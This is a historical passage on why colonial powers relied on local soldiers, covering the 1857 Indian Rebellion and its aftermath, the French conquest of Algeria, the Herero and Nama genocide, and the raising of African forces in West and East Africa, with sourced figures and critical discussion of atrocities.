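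The army was then introducing the Enfield rifle, which a soldier loaded by biting open a greased paper cartridge. Sepoys heard that the grease came from cows and pigs, which would defile both Hindus and Muslims. A regiment at Berhampore refused its cartridges in February 1857. In April the army changed the drill so that men tore the paper by hand, but by then many suspected a plot to make them Christians. Later that month skirmishers of the 3rd Light Cavalry at Meerut, north-east of Delhi, refused even blank cartridges, and a court-martial sentenced 85 of them to prison. On 10 May their comrades freed them, killed several officers and set out for Delhi, where they adopted the elderly Mughal king, Bahadur Shah, as their sovereign.

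David thinks a loose network of soldiers and discontented civilians used the cartridges as a pretext. In May, sepoys at Peshawar, on the north-west frontier, wrote to another regiment that they would have to bite cartridges on the 22nd, although the new drill had been in force for weeks. The mutineers also behaved like men looking for a new employer. They kept their regiments and ranks, held courts-martial, and marched off to serve Indian rulers who promised better terms. Nana Sahib, the adopted son of the last Peshwa, offered his colonels 750 rupees a month, whereas the Company had paid 67 to a subedar, the senior Indian officer in a company.

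Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Soldiers who expected to fight the British would have kept their discipline whatever their motive. Bahadur Shah's physician said the sepoys had mutinied "in the hope of worldly gain", but he was testifying to a British court at the king's trial. Conspirators would have picked a religious pretext only if they expected it to work.

At Aligarh, south-east of Delhi, sepoys mutinied over religion soon after showing their loyalty. Men of the 9th Native Infantry had helped to arrest a Brahmin landholder who urged them to mutiny, and a court of Indian officers sentenced him to death. As the regiment watched the hanging, one sepoy called the dead man a martyr to their religion, and the whole detachment mutinied, though it let its officers escape unharmed. Poor pay and prospects explain why the Bengal Army was ready to revolt, but not why this detachment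 mutinied when it did.

### How many men mutinied

David went through the army unit by unit to work out what its soldiers did. Many of his figures are estimates, and he leaves out men who were on leave when the rising began, perhaps a quarter of the regular force.

| Indian troops under Bengal | Mutinied | Disarmed or disbanded | Stayed loyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular army | 40,412 | 26,681 | 6,065 |
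| Irregular cavalry | 3,309 | 3,120 | 2,149 |
| Local corps, contingents and other irregulars | about 29,400 | 1,396 | about 32,200 |
| Total | about 73,000 | about 31,000 | about 40,000 |

The third row corrects an error in David's text, which gives the same figure, 17,129, for the contingent troops who mutinied and for those who stayed loyal. The mutinous units in his appendix add up to about 26,900. He puts the number who fought the British at about 50,000, because many mutineers went home. He seems to have started from the lower total, so 50,000 may be too few.

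In the regular army, 55 per cent of the men he counts mutinied and 8 per cent stayed loyal with their weapons. Nobody knows what the rest would have done. The British disarmed some regiments because they had found evidence of a plot and others as a precaution. Only two of the traditionally recruited infantry regiments kept their arms throughout. *Composition of the British Army After the Mutiny* says only 8,000 of the Bengal Army's 120,000 sepoys stayed in service afterwards, which is close to the table's total for loyal regulars and irregular cavalry.

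The contingents recruited largely from the same north Indian villages as the Bengal regiments, and most of the contingents in Awadh, Gwalior and the smaller states of central India mutinied too.

The British had about 43,000 European soldiers in all of India, and some of their regiments were away in Persia and Burma. Of the 19 European regiments in the Bengal presidency, 12 were in or near the Punjab, which the Company had conquered only eight years before. Just one regiment, at Lucknow, was stationed along the some 400 miles of the Ganges plain between Agra and Dinapore.

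### Why Madras and Bombay held

The Madras and Bombay armies had more than 90,000 Indian soldiers between them, and almost all stayed in service. The exceptions included part of a Bombay regiment, which mutinied at Kolhapur in July. But when two Bengal infantry regiments and an artillery company mutinied at Nasirabad, in Rajputana, the Bombay cavalry regiment stationed with them did not join.

These armies recruited from many communities and castes and had always enlisted men for service anywhere. Bengal's infantry came mostly from high-caste families in one part of Hindustan, and David thinks they learned from their officers' indulgence to use caste as an excuse to avoid unwelcome duty. According to an 1856 gazetteer on Victorian Web, Hindus, mostly of the higher castes, made up 83 per cent of Bengal's sepoys. Because sepoys were recruited through kin, a man often had relatives in another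 regiment who heard the same rumours and, living in the same village, would have to live with the consequences of his decision.

Home district seems to have mattered even within a regiment. At Lahore, officers of the disarmed 26th Native Infantry trusted the men of Awadh less than 140 Brahmins from Bihar, and separated the two groups. The 140 took no part in a mutiny in July. About 600 of the other men fled after it, and some 500 of them drowned, died fighting police and villagers, or were executed by firing party or hanging.

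Madras and Bombay troops served under different officers from the Bengal Army's, and the Company had not annexed their homelands the year before. Most were also hundreds of miles from Delhi. The comparison does not show which of these differences mattered most. The troops were not loyal by nature, since the mutineers at Vellore had belonged to the Madras Army.

### How the British recovered

The telegraph gave the British in the Punjab a head start. On 11 May two young signallers at Delhi got fragments of the news to Ambala, and clerks there passed them on to Lahore. The brigadier at Lahore, Stuart Corbett, had the news by the next morning. At about the same time, a magistrate's spies told him that his four Indian regiments planned to seize the fort on 15 May. On 13 May he paraded all four in front of a British infantry regiment and artillery, and disarmed them without a fight. That day British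 troops also took over the magazine at Ferozepore, the largest arsenal in upper India. At Peshawar the British disarmed most of the Indian garrison on 22 May.

The telegraph would have been little help without British troops at the other end to act on the warning. The British also killed a great many people. When the disarmed 51st Native Infantry rose at Peshawar in August, the British recaptured and executed more than 700 of its men.

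With the Punjab secure, the British could recruit there. Many Punjabis had fought the Company in the 1840s, and some resented the Hindustani sepoys who had helped to conquer them. The Company had also disbanded most of the old Sikh army, which left trained men without work. When most of the 55th Native Infantry fled into the hills, the eight Sikhs who stayed behind joined a new Punjabi regiment. According to Imy, 75,000 of the Bengal Army's 80,000 Indian soldiers were Punjabis by June 1858. That figure is too high if it covers every unit under Bengal, because the loyal Gurkha, Assamese and other local corps alone had more than 5,000 men. But the army had clearly replaced most of its infantry within a year.

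Allied forces also helped the Company. The Sikh princes of Patiala, Jind and Nabha guarded the road from the Punjab to Delhi, and Nepal's ruler, Jang Bahadur, later brought an army to fight around Lucknow. Sindhia, the ruler of Gwalior, had no loyal force strong enough to stop the mutineers in his state, who demanded money and asked him to lead them against Agra. He gave them three months' pay and promised them employment, which kept them where they were for the moment.

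The British retook Delhi in September 1857, before most of the reinforcements from Britain had arrived. Well under half of the men who stormed the city were British. The reinforcements mattered more in the campaigns of 1858. By 1859 there were 98,000 European soldiers in India, more than twice as many as before the rising.

They also had better muskets. A soldier with an Enfield could hit a target at several hundred yards, while most of the rebels had old smoothbores that were inaccurate beyond about one hundred. But some British regiments still carried smoothbores in the first summer, when the Company was in most danger, so the rifle probably did more to shorten the later campaigns than to decide the war.

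The soldiers had real power over their employer. They destroyed British authority across a large part of north India in weeks, and in August 1858 Parliament transferred India from the Company to the Crown. But the mutineers could not stop other Indians from enlisting. The British lost most of one of their three armies, and for every man who mutinied they still had about two in the other armies, the loyal corps and the new Punjabi regiments. If Madras, Bombay and the Punjab had joined the rising, some 40,000 Europeans scattered over the subcontinent could hardly have held much beyond the ports until help came.

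### Why the rebels could not pay their soldiers

The new rulers of Delhi wanted a professional army but could not pay its wages. In mid-May a proclamation in Bahadur Shah's name promised 10 rupees a month to every Company sepoy who joined him and 30 to every cavalryman. He had no treasury, and by 28 May his government was offering seven and nine. The cavalry settled for 20 after a quarrel with the infantry over who had taken the most plunder. Bahadur Shah told his son to accept no more recruits from outside the Company's regiments, because he could not collect the land tax until the country was at peace. By September the troops were asking for 573,000 rupees a month and threatening to sack the city, but he managed to pay only one rupee to each sepoy and two to each cavalryman.

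At Lucknow the rebel government promised sepoys 12 rupees, but one newspaper reported that nobody had received a full month's pay. The Company had given the mutineers poor wages and pensions, but their new employers had almost no revenue.

Without taxes, the rebels needed to borrow. In *The Mutiny and the Merchants*, Tirthankar Roy argues that Indian business affected the outcome because merchants and bankers largely withheld money and supplies from the rebels and supported the British. Calcutta, Bombay and Madras stayed in British hands, so a banker with trade or debts there had much to lose by backing Delhi. The rebels also robbed potential lenders. When the 12th Irregular Cavalry mutinied in Bihar in July, its men took 50,000 rupees from the regimental bank and then plundered the moneylenders' shops.

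Cause and effect are hard to separate here, because merchants refused to lend to soldiers who plundered, and soldiers plundered merchants when they went unpaid. Losing land tax revenue may have hurt the rebels as much as losing credit did. But the British could collect taxes and borrow throughout the war in the parts of India that had not risen.

### How the British redesigned the army

In July 1858 the government in London appointed a commission under Jonathan Peel, the Secretary of State for War, to decide what kind of army India should have. It questioned 47 witnesses and reported in March 1859. The commission wanted about 80,000 European soldiers in India, 50,000 of them in Bengal, and set a maximum number of Indian soldiers for each European. The limits applied only to cavalry and infantry, so the table leaves out other troops. The earlier numbers come from *East India Company armies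 on the eve of the Indian rebellion* (2013), which gives a slightly lower European total than David.

| Army | Europeans before the rising | Indians before the rising | Indians per European | The Peel Commission's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengal | 18,369 | 131,340 | 7.2 | 2 |
| Madras | 6,580 | 45,575 | 6.9 | 3 |
| Bombay | 7,782 | 42,294 | 5.4 | 3 |

The government kept roughly to the Bengal ratio until the First World War. This was expensive insurance against another rebellion, because British soldiers had to be sent to India and replaced when they fell ill, yet about two thirds of the army was still Indian. In 1930 a minister told the House of Commons that there were 2.4 Indian soldiers for each British one, though he warned that aircraft and tanks made the comparison with 1859 a poor one (Hansard, 1930).

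The British also abolished the regular Indian artillery, leaving Indians only a few batteries, mostly for mountain warfare. They grouped one British regiment with every two Indian ones, so that no major station would again be without British troops.

It was harder to decide whom to recruit. Some witnesses wanted men from every part of society, while one general wanted to recruit no Brahmins or Muslims from Hindustan. The commission recommended mixing communities within each regiment so that no group could easily conspire. Charles Wood, who became Secretary of State for India in 1859, also wanted regiments to differ from one another. If one regiment mutinied, he wrote, he would like the next to be "so alien that it would be ready to fire into it".

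From 1862, some Bengal infantry regiments recruited from one community, some mixed everybody together, and others gave each community its own company. Commanding officers reported that men who served together for years in the mixed regiments stopped caring about their differences, and the government feared that this comradeship could lead to another mutiny. It ended full mixing in Bengal in 1883, and Madras and Bombay gave it up a few years later. From then on, nearly every Indian soldier served in a company or regiment of his own community.

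### Martial races

The British explained their new recruiting grounds with the doctrine of martial races, which held that only certain Indian communities were fit to be soldiers. In 1879 an official inquiry, the Eden Commission, called the Punjab the "home of the most martial races of India". By 1893 only nine of the Bengal Army's 64 infantry regiments consisted of high-caste Hindus, who had made up most of the army before the rebellion.

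Imy traces the idea to 1857. Officials believed that Sikhs and Gurkhas had been the most loyal, and began to describe them as the most manly. Fear of a Russian invasion from the north-west also made it convenient to recruit near that frontier. Little evidence supported the doctrine as a theory of who could fight, since the high-caste sepoys whom officials now ranked lower had helped to conquer the Punjab a few years earlier.

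The doctrine did not predict loyalty very well either. At Benares on 4 June 1857 the British tried to disarm an Indian infantry regiment, and in the confusion the Sikh regiment beside it mutinied as well. By David's count, about 500 of the Sikhs joined the mutiny and about 240 stayed loyal. The doctrine did have practical uses, because it gave the favoured communities a reputation to protect and a steady income that they would lose if they rebelled.

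The reformers also dealt with some of the old complaints. They promoted Indian soldiers more on merit, put Indian officers in command of companies, and made service with a regiment more attractive to British officers. Cavalrymen got a pay rise, but an infantry sepoy's pay stayed at seven rupees until 1895.

The Indian army had 20 mutinies between 1858 and 1947, none of them before 1886. Most were small protests about pay, promotion or conditions, though in 1915 men of one regiment at Singapore killed some of their officers. David credits both the extra British troops and the better terms of service for the rarity of mutiny, but nobody can say which did more because they were introduced at the same time. The next large defection came in the Second World War, when Indian soldiers, like the mutineers of 1857, had another army to join. Thousands whom the Japanese had captured at Singapore joined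 the Indian National Army to fight the British.

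## Conquests fought mainly by European troops: Algeria and South-West Africa

Even after 1857, most of the soldiers in British India were Indian. But France conquered northern Algeria between 1830 and 1847, and Germany crushed the Herero and Nama of South-West Africa between 1904 and 1908, with armies that came overwhelmingly from Europe. These wars help show whether conquerors needed local soldiers or merely saved money by hiring them.

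### The French army in Algeria

In June 1830 about 37,000 French soldiers landed near Algiers, the capital of an Ottoman province. Its ruler, the dey, surrendered within three weeks. France then withdrew more than half of the army and spent most of the decade undecided whether to hold a few ports or take the whole country. Meanwhile Abd el-Kader, the son of the head of an Islamic brotherhood, won over many tribes in the west and centre and built a regular army of 10,000 to 20,000 men. The French recognised his authority over much of the interior in 1837. The peace broke down in 1839, when he raided French settlers near Algiers, and the French government decided to conquer the whole country.

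Linon (2009), in *Pourquoi un programme de construction d'hôpitaux militaires permanents en Algérie*, gives the army's strength and deaths for each year.

| Year | Soldiers in Algeria | Deaths in hospital | Deaths in combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1830 | 36,800 | 1,341 | 415 |
| 1831 | 17,190 | 1,005 | 55 |
| 1832 | 21,511 | 1,998 | 48 |
| 1833 | 26,681 | 2,512 | 64 |
| 1834 | 29,858 | 1,991 | 24 |
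| 1835 | 29,485 | 2,335 | 310 |
| 1836 | 29,897 | 2,139 | 606 |
| 1837 | 40,147 | 4,502 | 121 |
| 1838 | 48,167 | 2,413 | 150 |
| 1839 | 50,367 | 3,600 | 163 |
| 1840 | 61,264 | 9,567 | 227 |
| 1841 | 72,000 | 7,802 | 349 |
| 1842 | 70,853 | 5,588 | 225 |
| 1843 | 75,034 | 4,809 | 84 |
| 1844 | 82,037 | 4,664 | 167 |
| 1845 | 95,000 | 4,664 | 601 |
| 1846 | 99,700 | 6,862 | 116 |
| 1847 | 87,704 | 4,437 | 77 |

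Hospital deaths make up 95 per cent of the total of about 76,000. Some of these men probably died of wounds, so disease caused a smaller share, which Etemad puts at 80 to 90 per cent. The true total was higher, because the table leaves out sick men who died at a hospital on Minorca or after the army sent them back to France. The identical hospital figures for 1844 and 1845 look like a copying error.

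In 1840 about one in six soldiers in the French army in Algeria died. In September 1842 the army had about 21,000 men sick or convalescent, well over a third of its available strength. France responded by planning 22 permanent military hospitals and sending more troops. It could keep replacing its losses because it had conscription and Algeria was only a few days away by sea.

### Bugeaud's war on crops and herds

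General Thomas-Robert Bugeaud took over as governor-general in February 1841. Earlier commanders had spread their men over many small forts, which controlled little beyond the range of their guns and needed other troops to bring them supplies. Bugeaud closed most of these forts and concentrated on fourteen strongholds, seven on the coast and seven inland (Thoral 2015, *French Colonial Counter-Insurgency*). He left the heavy artillery behind and sent out fast columns to pursue Abd el-Kader's forces and attack the tribes that supported him.

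The columns relied on the *razzia*, a raid in which troops seized a tribe's animals and grain and often burned whatever they could not carry. In an 1840 speech, Bugeaud said that a European army could make an enemy give in by taking its cities, trade and industry, but that in Algeria he could find only agriculture to seize. In one raid in March 1843, French troops killed 150 of the Beni Zeroual, took 712 prisoners and 3,000 sheep, and lost 11 men. Linon quotes a letter from that January in which Bugeaud told the general at Oran that he hoped the general would destroy the resisting tribes, by famine if force was not enough.

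French troops also lit fires at the mouths of caves where people had taken refuge. The worst case was in the Dahra mountains, where they suffocated hundreds of the Ouled Riah. This must have happened in June 1845, not in late 1842 as Thoral says, because a Paris newspaper printed an eyewitness account in July 1845.

The historian Alain Ruscio, in an interview with RetroNews (2025), estimated that 400,000 to 500,000 Algerians died between 1830 and 1852, out of a population of about 4 million. He thinks only about 10,000 of the dead were soldiers of Abd el-Kader or of Ahmed Bey, who led the resistance in the east. Raids killed far more people than battles or cave fires did, because families who lost their food died of hunger and disease. Thoral uses older figures, in which the Algerian population fell from 3 million to 2.5 million, partly through emigration. The two estimates give similar losses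 but start from different populations, so the proportion who died is less certain than the number.

Bugeaud still wanted Algerians to cooperate, so he encouraged trade with the tribes and bribed their chiefs. In 1841 his chief interpreter, Léon Roches, went to ask Islamic scholars for a ruling that Muslims could live under Christian rule if resistance was hopeless and they could practise their religion. Scholars in Kairouan and Cairo drafted one, but it probably changed little because many tribes had already submitted. Abd el-Kader lost Morocco's support after Bugeaud defeated its army in 1844, and the Musée de l'Armée dates his surrender to 23 December 1847.

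### The Algerians who fought for France

The French wanted local soldiers from the start. Frémeaux (2009), in *Les premières troupes supplétives en Algérie*, explains that French troops suffered badly from fever, thirst and long marches, knew neither the country nor its languages, and could not do their own scouting. In 1830 the French began forming the zouaves, infantry battalions named after the Zouaoua, a confederation of the Kabyle people. But the zouaves later became an entirely French corps, so their presence in a campaign does not by itself prove that Algerians fought in it.

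Locally raised "Turkish" units are better evidence of local help. De Fleurian's (2019) campaign chronicle, in *Campagnes de 1830 à 1907*, lists the Constantine unit in five of the seven operations in Constantine province in 1838. He leaves out the many fights in which loyal tribes fought beside the French, so his list understates local help.

The most useful of these tribes had done the same work for the Ottomans, who had only about 15,000 regular infantry in the country, all recruited in Anatolia. The Ottomans depended on *makhzen* tribes to collect taxes and put down revolts. These tribes held state land and paid no tax in return for keeping armed horsemen ready. After the Ottomans left, several *makhzen* tribes joined the French. The Douair and Zmela, near Oran, signed a treaty with the French in 1835 and supplied 500 to 800 horsemen. Their chief, Mustapha Ben Ismaël, became a French general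 in 1841 and died in battle two years later at nearly 80.

Other horsemen, some of them called spahis, served permanently under French officers in charge of local administration. They lived with their families, owned their weapons and horses, and could leave when they liked, except in battle. Their wages usually came from local taxes rather than the army's budget. The French also called up *goums*, temporary bands under tribal chiefs, but these were much less dependable. Some pretended to plunder the enemy and later sold the goods back to their owners. Some officers thought the goums were useful only for keeping a district's fighting men where the French could watch them.

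Etemad says that more than 90 per cent of the conquering army came from France. This is about right for regular soldiers: Frémeaux counts about 10,000 local men among 90,000 regulars in 1864, and there were probably fewer earlier. But he also counts 3,000 to 5,000 permanent irregular horsemen around 1850, alongside 70,000 regulars. If a tenth of those regulars were Algerian, local men made up 14 to 16 per cent of the full-time force, not counting the goums.

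They were also concentrated where the French were weakest. The standard column that Thoral describes had 4,000 infantry, 2,000 French cavalry and 1,000 spahis, so a third of its horsemen were local. Irregular horsemen found the tribe that a column was going to attack, charged first and chased those who fled. France could fill its infantry with Frenchmen, but even with almost 100,000 soldiers it relied on Algerians to find the enemy.

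### South-West Africa, 1904–1908

Germany claimed South-West Africa in 1884 and at first ruled it much as Robinson's theory of collaboration predicts. Governor Theodor Leutwein had fewer than a thousand soldiers, so he made treaties with African leaders and used the men of one group against another. Hendrik Witbooi, the most powerful leader of the Nama, submitted in 1894 and for the next ten years sent men to fight in German campaigns.

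In January 1904 the Herero, cattle herders who were losing land and animals to settlers and traders, rebelled and killed more than a hundred Germans. The German government gave the command to General Lothar von Trotha and sent reinforcements. At the peak about 14,000 German soldiers were in the colony, and estimates of how many served during the whole war usually range from 15,000 to 20,000. About 1,500 of them died, roughly half from disease. The war cost the German state nearly 600 million marks, partly because almost all the army's supplies had to come by sea and then cross dry country by ox-wagon.

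Local men provided little of the fighting force. About a hundred of Witbooi's men marched with the Germans against the Herero, as did some of the Rehoboth Basters, a community of mixed African and European descent. In October 1904 Witbooi rebelled, and many other Nama followed. The Germans disarmed the Witbooi fighters who were still with them and deported them to Togo. The Basters stayed on the German side.

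By then the war against the Herero had become a genocide. In August Trotha attacked them at the Waterberg, a plateau where they had gathered with their families and cattle. Most of those who escaped fled into the Omaheke, a dry region to the east, and German troops kept them from the waterholes. On 2 October Trotha proclaimed that his soldiers would shoot any Herero man they found inside the colony, and that they would no longer take in women and children but would drive them away or fire on them. The government in Berlin made him withdraw the order in December, when thousands had already died of thirst.

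The army then held the surviving Herero, and later the Nama, in camps and made prisoners work on railways and harbours and for private firms. By its own count, 7,682 of about 17,000 prisoners had died by March 1907. Nobody had counted the Herero before the war, but they are usually thought to have numbered up to 80,000. A 1911 census found about 15,000. The Nama population fell from about 20,000 to 10,000. In 2021 the German government acknowledged these killings as genocide.

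The war gave Germany control of the centre and south of the colony, where few people lived. The Germans never conquered the Ovambo in the north, who were more numerous than the Herero and Nama.

### The Dutch East Indies

The Dutch army in the East Indies falls between the British and French cases. Its European share averaged about 40 per cent over the whole conquest, but Etemad puts it at only 30 per cent around 1913, so it must have been above 40 per cent at some earlier point. The islands had far more people than Algeria, and the Netherlands had far fewer people than France to recruit from.

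Etemad thinks the Dutch managed to expand beyond Java only once they recruited more local men. The war in Aceh, in northern Sumatra, partly supports this. The Dutch attacked in 1873 and were still fighting thirty years later. In 1890 they formed a light infantry corps, largely of Ambonese and Javanese soldiers under European officers, which could follow the Acehnese into the forest in small patrols. The corps did much to break the resistance, but the Dutch also changed their commanders and their policy towards local chiefs in the 1890s, so recruitment was only one of several causes.

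Taxes and other levies on Java paid for the conquest of the other islands, so Dutch taxpayers did not have to cover most of the cost, even though the army included unusually many Europeans.

### What European soldiers cost

Etemad says that on the eve of the First World War a Senegalese tirailleur cost 500 francs and a French soldier 1,137, presumably per year. The second figure seems to be for a soldier serving in France, and he adds that a fuller costing would widen the gap. He does not say whether either sum covers pensions, sea passages or the replacement of men who died. His figures need some care, because he gives 111 and 37 francs for the eve of the Second World War and calls the ratio two to one, when it is three to one.

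The cost of a French soldier in a colony therefore has to be assumed. The table below gives the yearly cost of an army of 10,000 at the cost per soldier in France, and at two and three times that. Three times is Etemad's ratio for a European soldier in India in the mid-nineteenth century.

| Army of 10,000 | French soldier at 1,137 francs | At 2,274 francs | At 3,411 francs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% local | 5.6 million | 6.8 million | 7.9 million |
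| 10% local | 10.7 million | 21.0 million | 31.2 million |

The mostly French army costs almost twice as much as the mostly local one at the lowest price and about four times as much at the highest. In the mostly local army, local soldiers account for 80 per cent of the budget at the lowest price, while the thousand Frenchmen account for more than two fifths of it at the highest.

The actual wars were expensive too. The first decade in Algeria cost 350 million francs, according to Thoral. That is roughly 1,000 francs per soldier per year, based on the yearly troop numbers in the first table, though the total probably includes forts, roads and other costs of occupation. The South-West African war cost about 140 million dollars at the exchange rate of the time, seven times as much as the average British colonial campaign of the previous half-century.

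France and Germany could rely mainly on European troops because they were fighting small populations. In 1846 France had one soldier in Algeria for every 30 to 40 people who had lived there in 1830. In South-West Africa, Germany had about one for every seven Herero and Nama. At the Algerian ratio, conquering India's 315 million people in 1913 would have required an army of 8 to 10 million. Britain held India with roughly 300,000 soldiers, most of them Indian. A garrison needs fewer men than an army of conquest, but even a tenth of the Algerian ratio would have meant at least 800,000 Europeans, more than three times Britain's whole regular army at the time.

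Local soldiers saved France money in Algeria, but Britain could not have held India without them. Even in Algeria, the Ottomans had managed with about 15,000 foreign infantry because they relied so heavily on the makhzen tribes. The Ottomans asked for less than the French did, since they wanted taxes and left the land to the people who farmed it.

### Settlers and the fear of arming the population

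According to Etemad, Algeria and South-West Africa were exceptions because France and Germany hoped to fill them with European settlers, as Britain had done in Australia. They therefore had good reason not to arm and train the people whose land they meant to take. Etemad adds that in Algeria the French feared Muslim recruits would turn their weapons on them.

The timing in Algeria does not fit this explanation well. The French began recruiting local men in 1830, years before they decided to take the whole country. According to Etemad himself, the first regular units of Algerian tirailleurs date from 1842, when Bugeaud was in the middle of his conquest and strongly favoured settlement. He was also arming the makhzen tribes. If the French had been determined to keep weapons away from Algerians, they would have cut back on arming them at this point.

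Frémeaux thinks Algerians were unwilling to join the regular army. Many were ready to fight for pay or plunder, or against a rival clan, and nearly every man could handle a gun. But they expected to fight beside their relatives under leaders they knew and then go home. A French soldier lived in barracks, carried a heavy pack "like a servant" and signed up for years, which seemed to Algerians close to slavery. Their families also feared that he would stop eating and praying as a Muslim. This explains why the French easily found irregular horsemen but struggled to recruit infantry. It also suggests that Algeria lacked a custom found in north India, where peasant families had been sending sons away to serve as paid infantrymen for centuries.

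Bugeaud also distrusted Algerian troops. He believed they would stay loyal only while they thought France was winning, so he wanted them to supplement a strong French army and never form its core. He did trust the settlers with guns, and in 1841 he put their militias under army command.

In South-West Africa the Germans used Nama fighters for ten years while settlers were taking land, and stopped only when the Nama rebelled. Settler governments elsewhere also armed some of the people whose land they wanted. In New Zealand, Maori allies did much of the fighting for the colonial side in the later 1860s. Wanting land probably made conquerors more cautious about whom they armed, and it certainly made them more willing to pay for European troops, but they still used local men whom they could trust to fight someone else.

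### Being needed and being spared

A conqueror who depends on local people has a practical reason to keep them alive. Early in 1904, Leutwein warned against destroying the Herero because the colony needed them as herdsmen and labourers. Trotha ignored him. He had thousands of German soldiers and supplies from overseas, and he would not have to find farm workers afterwards. The settlers were soon short of labour. In 1907 the colonial government introduced passes and labour rules that forced most of the surviving Africans to work for Europeans, and employers brought in Ovambo workers from the north.

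The Herero case therefore fits the idea that people are in more danger when an armed force does not need them. It also shows that this need protects people only if whoever gives the orders feels it. After Berlin withdrew the extermination order, the army put its prisoners to work, and almost half of them died within about two and a half years. Employers could work prisoners to death because the prisoners had no way to leave.

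Algeria supports the idea less strongly. The French army did not need Algerian infantry, and it destroyed the food of whole districts. But it used hunger to make tribes submit, and usually stopped raiding those that did, because it wanted them to farm and pay taxes. Ruscio told RetroNews that the French wanted to crush the population but had no genocidal intent. He estimates that 10 to 12.5 per cent of Algerians died, whereas perhaps four fifths of the Herero did. Both armies were overwhelmingly European and both governments wanted land for settlers, so other factors must account for most of this difference, including Trotha himself and the desert into which he drove the Herero.

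The strongest evidence against the idea comes from colonies that could not function without local people. In the Congo Free State, the private colony of King Leopold II of Belgium, companies needed villagers to collect wild rubber. When a village failed to deliver enough, soldiers, nearly all of them African, took hostages and killed or mutilated people. Estimates of deaths from violence, hunger and disease vary, but many run into the millions. German East Africa is an even closer comparison with South-West Africa, because Germany was fighting in both colonies at the same time. Its army in East Africa consisted mostly of African soldiers, called askaris, and its officials wanted Africans to grow cotton. When people in the south rebelled in 1905, the army burned their crops and villages, and most of the victims died in the famine that followed. Estimates of the dead range from 75,000 to 300,000.

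In these colonies the government needed workers, but it could treat any one village as expendable. Officials who expected to leave in a few years also had little reason to care whether the district would have enough people twenty years later. Needing labour may discourage a conqueror from killing everyone, but it has not prevented killing on an enormous scale.

Armed service gave people somewhat better protection, because a man with a horse and a gun could stop helping or change sides. The Douair and Zmela paid no taxes, and the Rehoboth Basters kept their land when the Germans confiscated that of the Herero and most of the Nama. But the protection lasted only while the conqueror trusted the whole group. Witbooi fighters were serving in the German army when their relatives rebelled. The Germans sent these fighters to Togo, and most of them died in exile.

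## African soldiers in the conquest of West and East Africa

France paid for a mostly European army in Algeria, and Germany did the same in South-West Africa, but neither did so in the rest of its African empire. France took most of the Western Sudan, the savanna south of the Sahara, with African infantry called the tirailleurs sénégalais. Germany took East Africa with the Schutztruppe ("protection force"), in which German officers commanded African soldiers called askaris. The East India Company had found villages in north India where families already treated soldiering as a trade. The French and Germans started with fewer such volunteers, so they filled their first companies largely with slaves, former slaves and men from far away.

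### How France bought its first tirailleurs

The French had long used African guards in Senegal. Chemins de mémoire's *History of the Senegalese tirailleurs* traces them to the *laptots*, trusted former slaves who protected the ships of the French East India Company in the eighteenth century. Later the army bought slaves as recruits. 1914-1918-online's *Tirailleurs Sénégalais* (2016) explains that it paid the enlistment bonus to a slave's master, and the slave became legally free but owed the army twelve to fourteen years of service. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1848, so officials could describe these purchases as liberation, but some traders responded by enslaving more people to sell to the recruiters.

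Louis Faidherbe, the governor of Senegal, wanted a more respectable force and hoped that professional units would attract young men of higher status. The army had formed two African companies in 1853, according to Africultures' *Domesticated or Savage?*, and on 21 July 1857 Napoleon III signed a decree that made the tirailleurs a permanent corps.

Few free men volunteered for the Tirailleurs Sénégalais, France's West African corps. Laumann (1993), reviewing the main social history of the corps, Myron Echenberg's *Colonial Conscripts* (1991), reports that free men did not want to join a force made up mainly of slaves, and that many civilian jobs paid better. The army therefore kept taking slaves and prisoners of war, which continued to put free men off. The corps still had only two regiments at the end of the nineteenth century, and in 1912 the government turned to partial conscription.

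Tirailleurs supplemented their pay with plunder, which included captives. The French politician Paul Vigné d'Octon published a participant's account of the fall of Sikasso in 1898, in which officers divided about 4,000 captives among the troops. Vigné d'Octon chose evidence that supported his campaign against colonial abuses, but many tirailleurs did find wives among captured or recently freed women. A man could thus leave slavery by joining the army and then acquire a woman who had as little choice as he once had. Zimmerman (2020) argues in *Militarizing Marriage* that the exploitation of women was fundamental to French expansion.

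### Two French columns in the Sudan

In February 1890 Colonel Louis Archinard marched on Segu, a city on the Niger. It belonged to the Tukulor empire, which had conquered the local Bambara people about thirty years before. Archinard had roughly 100 Europeans and 600 to 700 African regulars, most of them tirailleurs. More than a thousand Bambara probably joined him as allied forces or carriers, though counts of them are much rougher. Segu fell on 6 April with hardly a fight after the French shelled it. Much like the Tlaxcalans, the Bambara had got rid of one conqueror by helping another. Archinard put a Bambara prince on the throne but had him shot within two months because he suspected a plot.

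At the end of 1898, Captain Paul Voulet and Lieutenant Julien Chanoine led a mission east from the French Sudan towards Lake Chad. It is usually said to have had nine Europeans, 70 African regulars, 30 interpreters, about 400 auxiliaries and 800 carriers. On these figures, fewer than one person in a hundred was European, and about three in five were carriers. Voulet had attracted the auxiliaries with promises of booty and forced the carriers to come.

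The column burned towns and killed thousands of people on its way. When Paris sent Colonel Jean-François Klobb to take over, Voulet had him shot in July 1899. Voulet then told his soldiers that he was no longer a Frenchman and would found his own kingdom. Within days they killed both him and Chanoine. They had obeyed him through months of massacres, but if they had followed him as outlaws, they could not have gone back to their homes and families in the French Sudan.

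### How Wissmann raised an army in 1889

Germany needed an army in East Africa because a private company had started a war it could not win. In 1888 the German East Africa Company took over the coastal ports, and the towns rose against it. German marines could defend Bagamoyo and Dar es Salaam but were too few to go inland. Chancellor Otto von Bismarck got about £100,000 from the German parliament by presenting a military expedition as a campaign against the slave trade. Von Herff (1991) notes in *They walk through the fire like the blondest German* that the sum was deliberately too small to pay for an army of German soldiers.

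Hermann Wissmann, an explorer, took command of the expedition. He thought white soldiers were morally superior, but that black soldiers were hardier and less demanding about food and lodging. His recruiters signed up 600 "Sudanese" in Cairo. Moyd (2011), in *Making the Household, Making the State*, puts the word in quotation marks because it covered men of many origins, including veterans of the Egyptian army and military slaves. Slavery had therefore helped to supply soldiers for an expedition that Bismarck had sold as a blow against slavery. Some of the recruits had fought in the 1880s against the Mahdi, the religious leader whose followers drove Egypt out of the Sudan.

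With Portuguese permission, Wissmann also hired 100 Shangaan warriors from what is now Mozambique. He grouped the Africans into companies by origin. He had 25 German officers and 56 non-commissioned officers, and the whole force numbered 925 in May 1889. The remaining 140 or so probably included the company's former guards and other men from the region.

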